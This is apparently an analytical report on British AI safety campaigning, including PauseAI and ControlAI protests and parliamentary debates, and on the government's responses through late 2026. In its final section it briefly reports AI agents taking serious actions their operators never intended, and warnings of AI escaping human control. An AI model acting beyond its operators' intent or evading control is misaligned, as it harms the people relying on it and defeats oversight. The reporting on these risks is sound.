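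### The next Gemini

Miller reported that Google did give AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release, "a couple of months after the letter was published". On 11 December 2025, in a statement announcing a wider partnership with AISI, Google DeepMind (2025) said it worked with "other external experts", again naming Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, to test models including Gemini 3. The word "other" suggests that AISI also tested the model, but the passage gives no dates.

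Google published faster for Gemini 3 Pro. It issued its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers dangers including biological weapons and cyber-attacks, in November 2025. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the model card and safety results came with the public release this time, but complained that Google had not named its outside testers. Google therefore seems to have made progress on the letter's second demand, and slower progress on the third.

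The letter may have contributed, but the order of events is weak evidence that it did. The press had been criticising Google since April, and OpenAI was already giving AISI early access. Google also revised its safety framework in September 2025 and was expanding its work with AISI that autumn, and either could have led to earlier testing without the letter. Miller mentions the two events together but does not claim that one caused the other. The evidence is stronger that the letter prompted Google to name its testers in August, because the company had ignored the same question in April and answered it when TIME asked about the letter.

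The improvement did not hold for every release. In early 2026 Google released a much more capable version of Gemini 3 Deep Think without a safety report, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google said the upgrade did not technically trigger its own framework's requirements, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. In 2025 it had likewise explained a missing report by calling the release "experimental".

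### From a mock trial to a march

Two months before the letter, on 30 June 2025, PauseAI UK supporters made the same three demands at a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross. The organiser, Ella Hughes, said Google needed a reminder that people were paying attention "even if the politicians are letting things slide", as Loubser reported in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. One protester wanted AI companies to face the same regulation as "a meat packer or a hairdresser". Miller said politicians could no longer plead ignorance, because experts had told them of the danger.

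The turnout is a poor measure of British opinion. PauseAI had advertised more than 100 attendees, but later estimates range from a few dozen to about 75. That month the group had brought some 60 volunteers from around the world to London for a training conference, and the man who mentioned hairdressers had flown in from Philadelphia.

The group's work inside Parliament was also modest. Its October 2025 screening of a documentary about a proposed Californian AI law drew two MPs, one peer and four or five staff. The group had more success with Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who had signed the letter. He used the group's notes for a speech in a December debate and tabled one of its proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

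On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK held a much larger protest with a new group, Pull the Plug. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up the group at the end of 2025. It wants citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on policy, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops. The protesters marched from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta and Google DeepMind, then discussed their fears in small groups.

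Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak and reported Pull the Plug's estimate of 500 over the whole day. PauseAI (2026) said "more than 300". A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed "thousands", well above both organisers' figures.

The marchers' official demand was that the head of every AI company support a pause in principle, which PauseAI took to mean agreeing to stop if all the others stopped too and independent auditors confirmed it. Hassabis had already said he would. PauseAI's press release also criticised Starmer's government for producing "no new legislation, not even a consultation".

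Many marchers had other worries. Transformer's reporter heard about data centres and water use, and met illustrators who accused AI companies of scraping and replacing their work. One of them had spent six hours on a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), written by a first-time protester who expected superintelligence to kill everyone but was otherwise enthusiastic about AI, called the concern about water "dumb". The alliance made the march bigger but its message to ministers less clear. A government could have addressed many of these people's concerns with rules on copyright or data centres, without regulating frontier AI.

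### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller wrote in 2026 that attendance at the group's protests had doubled "approximately every 7 months". A sympathetic commenter challenged this with rough turnout figures, and Miller accepted that the criticisms were "basically valid". He said that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number, and that he meant only that protests were growing faster and faster. The table also includes the largest protest since then.

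| Date | Estimated attendance |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 20 |
| May 2024 | about 20 |
| 30 June 2025 | a few dozen to 75 |
| 28 February 2026 | about 300 at peak, perhaps half of them for PauseAI |
| 21 November 2026 | about 1,000 |

Attendance did double every seven months on average, growing from 20 to 300 over those 27 months. But about half the February marchers came through Pull the Plug, and counting only the other 150 gives a doubling time of about nine months. Miller thought 150 was a little low, since many people had come for both groups. Attendance also didn't grow between the first two protests, and another in February 2025 drew unusually few people.

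He attributed that low turnout to being busy and putting less work into organising. This partly conflicts with his theory that progress in AI is the main thing driving growth. If attendance depends heavily on how hard a few organisers work, money and staff may matter as much as the technology.

The protests of late 2026, after Starmer had left office, favour Miller's theory somewhat more. Campaigners gathered at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September, according to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, or on 16 September, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Days earlier Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign after that warning and news of AI agents hacking companies.

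On 21 November about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Turnout would have been only about 700 if it had doubled every seven months from February's 300.

Two weeks later Pull the Plug led its own march from the BBC to Downing Street over misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment. Hundreds joined the march, which it organised with Extinction Rebellion, as Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

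Miller hopes eventually to bring a million people to Westminster and force a prime minister to open negotiations on a pause. If numbers doubled every seven months, growing from 1,000 to a million would take almost six years. He does not expect steady growth to be enough, and his scenario depends on an AI catastrophe that frightens millions of people without killing them.

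## The government's answers, and where the two sides disagree

Starmer's ministers disputed the campaigners' remedy but rarely said they were wrong about superintelligence. In December 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, wrote in an answer reproduced by Westminster Brief that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". Lloyd and Lord Leong in the Lords, and Kanishka Narayan in the Commons, made much the same case each time, and parts of it were strong.

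### The case for relying on existing regulators

Ministers said AI is a general-purpose technology. One model can draft a letter, sift job applications or help a doctor read a scan. They argued that the harm it does depends largely on the use, and that existing regulators already understand most uses. Narayan told MPs that regulation worked best at the point of use, where "tractable action is most feasible". According to Westminster Brief's transcript, he said data protection and equality law already covered software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, competition law covered algorithms that collude on prices, and the Online Safety Act covered illegal content. The Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley made the same point, comparing rules for AI as a technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car.

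Ministers relied on AISI to deal with dangers that come from the model itself. Leong argued that without a shared scientific understanding of these systems, Britain might underreact to real threats or needlessly hold back innovation. According to a written answer on Westminster Brief, AISI's findings also led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment".

Ministers did not accept that growth conflicted with safety. Leong said people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. Lloyd went further, saying that being a leader in AI would keep Britain "safest of all" because it matters who builds the models and owns the infrastructure. So the government was putting about £500 million into British AI firms and speeding up data centre construction.

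This is a good argument against a single statute for every kind of AI, which Leong thought would be very difficult to write because "we may miss something". But Labour had promised a much narrower law for a handful of developers. Ministers seldom explained why that law would be a mistake, and they declined to speculate about future legislation.

### What MPs and peers asked for

On 10 December 2025 the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a 90-minute debate in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs can question a minister but cannot change the law. He asked for a cross-party AI bill and an AI select committee. Anneliese Dodds wanted a timetable for the bill and compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Shockat Adam wanted a stronger statutory remit for the AI Security Institute. Ben Lake asked the government to bring the United States and China together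 and seek a global ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Other MPs raised copyright, sign language and scams.

On narrower subjects, Narayan said the government would consider what more to do about chatbots and was creating a criminal offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse. On the bill, he promised only to keep Parliament updated on "the timings of any consultation". He answered Lake by listing Britain's work with its allies, without mentioning a prohibition. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, complained that the technology secretary had already suggested there would be no generally applicable AI law before the next election.

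In the Lords on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax raised the extinction threat and called for a ban. Other peers raised more practical proposals (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Kidron asked for AISI to have more power and autonomy, and Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. Leong acknowledged that some experts thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, could arrive by 2030. He also pointed to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable. He did not mention extinction, and he said the recent warning about AI from the head of MI5 was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios".

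Three weeks later Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Several peers supported him, but the House was more divided than one might expect from ControlAI's list of signatories. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought it unenforceable, and the Labour peer Lord Stevenson asked Lloyd to confirm that she had no plan to suppress superintelligence. In her reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lloyd neither backed nor rejected a moratorium. She said the government was prepared to "take further action", but would not discuss legislation in advance. Tarassenko had also asked when a consultation on regulating general AI would begin, but she gave no date.

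On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked about superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Another speaker complained that leading companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the government would legislate "where necessary", but carefully. Peers asked again about AI legislation on 16 July, four days before Starmer left office. Westminster Brief reports that the minister cited the Regulating for Growth Bill, although that bill would relax the rules on trying out AI products.

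### Can regulators of uses reach the developer of a general model?

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who also advises a law firm on AI, interrupted Leong on 8 January to ask whether the government's approach was "giving a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI had several levels, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?" He said the government was still working that out with people in the field. The King had announced eighteen months earlier that the government would seek to legislate.

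Clement-Jones had the stronger argument in this exchange. In his January answer on Westminster Brief about blocking models that could help people make weapons, Narayan gave two examples of existing powers. The Procurement Act 2023 can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and various laws offer protection against chemical and biological incidents. A developer banned from public contracts would lose some business but could still release the model to everyone else. The laws on chemical and biological incidents presumably apply mainly to people handling dangerous materials, who might already have had the model's help.

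Some of the existing law is untested even in ordinary sectors. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, told Narayan that she knew of no British case about the kind of algorithmic bias she had described. He offered to look at any gaps she found.

The government also departed from its own principle with its offence on AI models built for child abuse, which applies to the model itself. Ministers therefore accepted that some models are dangerous enough to ban regardless of their owners' stated purpose. They could still argue that a ban is easier to justify in this case because such a model has no legitimate use, while a frontier model has thousands.

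A worked example would settle most of this disagreement. Suppose AISI finds on a Monday that a model due for release on Friday would seriously help someone make a nerve agent, and the developer intends to release it anyway. If existing law is enough, ministers should be able to say which regulator would act before Friday and under which power.

### Is voluntary access for AISI enough?

Lloyd told the Lords that close collaboration with developers had allowed AISI to test more than 30 models, and that "we think this is the best way to proceed". There are good reasons to think so. Companies may show more to a helpful tester than to an inspector, and AISI can adapt its tests faster than Parliament can amend a law. AISI got access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release.

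The figure of 30 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Narayan used it in October 2025, and ministers were still using it months later, so it may have been a stock phrase. Ministers also did not say how many important models AISI had missed. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan replied, in Westminster Brief, that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing. There may be commercial or security reasons for withholding this information, but Parliament cannot check whether the voluntary system works without it.

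Early access did not work well in at least one important case, because Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public could use it. Early access also does not settle what happens when AISI finds a problem. If the peer's account of Mythos and Fable was right, Anthropic released both models despite what AISI had found. In that case, a duty to submit models for testing would have made no difference, since AISI had already tested them. Only a power to delay release would have changed the outcome.

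Tarassenko was more cautious than the campaigners. He wanted the government to consult on the pros and cons of requiring companies to open their models to AISI. One drawback might be that companies would give inspectors only what the law required. The government could test the existing system much more easily by publishing, after each major release, when AISI got access, for how long, and whether the developer fixed the serious problems AISI found. A law would add little to companies' burden if nearly all of them already cooperate, but the case for voluntary testing would be much weaker if several do not.

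### Would a British law matter if the leading developers are abroad?

The Conservative peer Lord Markham accepted that superintelligence was dangerous, but worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first. He argued that it would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so a one-sided moratorium would hold the West back. Spencer thought it naive to expect hostile states to observe international rules.

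Markham is right that a British ban could not stop foreign governments. But al-Qaeda is a poor example, because frontier AI depends on advanced chips in enormous data centres. Goldsmith pointed out that very few machines can make those chips, which gives governments a way to monitor and control development. This would help a treaty more than a purely British law. It might become less useful if developers learned to build powerful systems with fewer chips.

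Supporters of a treaty relied on precedents. Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clement-Jones wrongly said that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within two years. Universal ratification took until 2009. Baroness Harding gave a more modest British example, the committee on human fertilisation that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired in the early 1980s. It proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only about two days. The limit has lasted 40 years, and Hunt said the committee's work had helped to set a global standard. The example shows that a country can set a rule before the technology arrives, although embryo researchers were not in a race between superpowers.

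Foreign ownership is a weaker objection to more ordinary duties, such as testing and disclosure. Leong himself told peers that Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of their revenue under the Online Safety Act, which covers American platforms. Britain could also make access to its market conditional on safety tests. But it would have to be willing to lose the models of companies that refused, and Leong conceded that US companies were the main providers of frontier AI. The government had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to secure Britain's access to their models.

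The American government has much more leverage than Britain's. According to Westminster Brief, a peer noted on 16 June 2026 that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act when his administration forced the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable. Britain had tested both models but could not have forced their withdrawal.

A British law could probably improve what companies disclose about the models they sell in Britain, but it could not prevent superintelligence by itself. The European Union's AI Act is a partial test of whether such a law would improve disclosure. If American developers obey the Act and keep selling in Europe, they would probably accept similar duties in Britain, though the British market is smaller. Only negotiations with the United States and China can show whether a treaty is possible.

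### Did the industry have ministers' ear?

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had accused AI companies of lobbying to stall regulation. By one count, ministers held at least 530 meetings related to AI between late 2024 and 2025, and those at the technology department had 8.7 industry participants for every participant from outside industry. Nearly all of ControlAI's 160 or so meetings were with legislators, who could ask the government to introduce a bill but not force it to.

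The imbalance is large, but such counts leave out informal contact and don't show what anyone said or whether a minister changed policy as a result. A technology department will naturally meet technology companies, many of which use AI or sell it to businesses and have no stake in a law on frontier models. AISI would struggle to test models without talking to their developers. Views within the industry also differed. Baroness Cass quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that companies alone should not make all the decisions about how to build AI.

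The government had financial ties to the industry. In the week of the moratorium debate, it announced a programme to bring AI experts into public services, with $1 million from Meta. This makes the charge of undue influence more plausible, but fear of offending Trump is a good rival explanation for the missing bill. Drafts of the bill would be better evidence than any count of meetings, particularly if they showed which provisions were dropped and who had objected to them.

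### What changed under Burnham

Narayan kept the AI brief, in a more senior post, when Andy Burnham took over in July 2026. In February he was "Minister for AI Opportunities", as listed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). By September he was Minister for AI and attended Cabinet, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons science committee.

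Several times that summer, AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators never intended. In a written statement on 7 September, Narayan set out the government's response, a new team to deal with incidents involving such agents. According to Rough, *Computer Weekly* compared the team to first responders for cyber-attacks. The team would help the state respond to accidents but would not require developers to prevent them.

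The next day the government said that Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence was not the "right approach". But it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo. Later that month Goldsmith asked what Britain was discussing with other governments. Lord Wood, answering for the Foreign Office in Westminster Brief, restated the context-based approach, "enabling targeted action where required".

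Burnham himself sounded very different on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". As Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported, he wanted countries to agree on four "guardrails":

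- **Human control.** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Misuse.** Developers should build AI as a force for good and keep it away from "bad actors".

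He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He hoped to agree an international compact there. He had spoken two days earlier to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Burnham also had AISI publish a letter its directors had sent him, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the directors were "highly uncertain". They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

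AISI once found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then were improving even faster. Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five. These figures are about hacking, so they are better evidence of growing danger from cyber-attacks than of AI learning to improve itself.

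The directors also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was already under way. This weakens the case Starmer's ministers had made for gathering evidence before writing rules. If AISI is right, the government may have to either legislate while the evidence is uncertain or legislate too late.

Burnham had changed the government's account of the danger. In March, Narayan had written in Westminster Brief that "many experts" took the possible loss of control over AI seriously. Burnham now presented it as his own concern and a reason for urgent international action. But neither Self nor Woollacott reported a promise of a frontier AI bill or of legal powers for AISI. Britain could require independent checks by law without waiting for the G20, at least for developers that do business in Britain. International agreement may also be difficult. In September, the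 law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reported that the United States had secured G20 agreement on light-touch AI regulation.

On 30 November the government announced one small legislative step, after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham said AI tools had enabled. Ministers would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit to reviewing whether its new rules should cover government services. They also planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.
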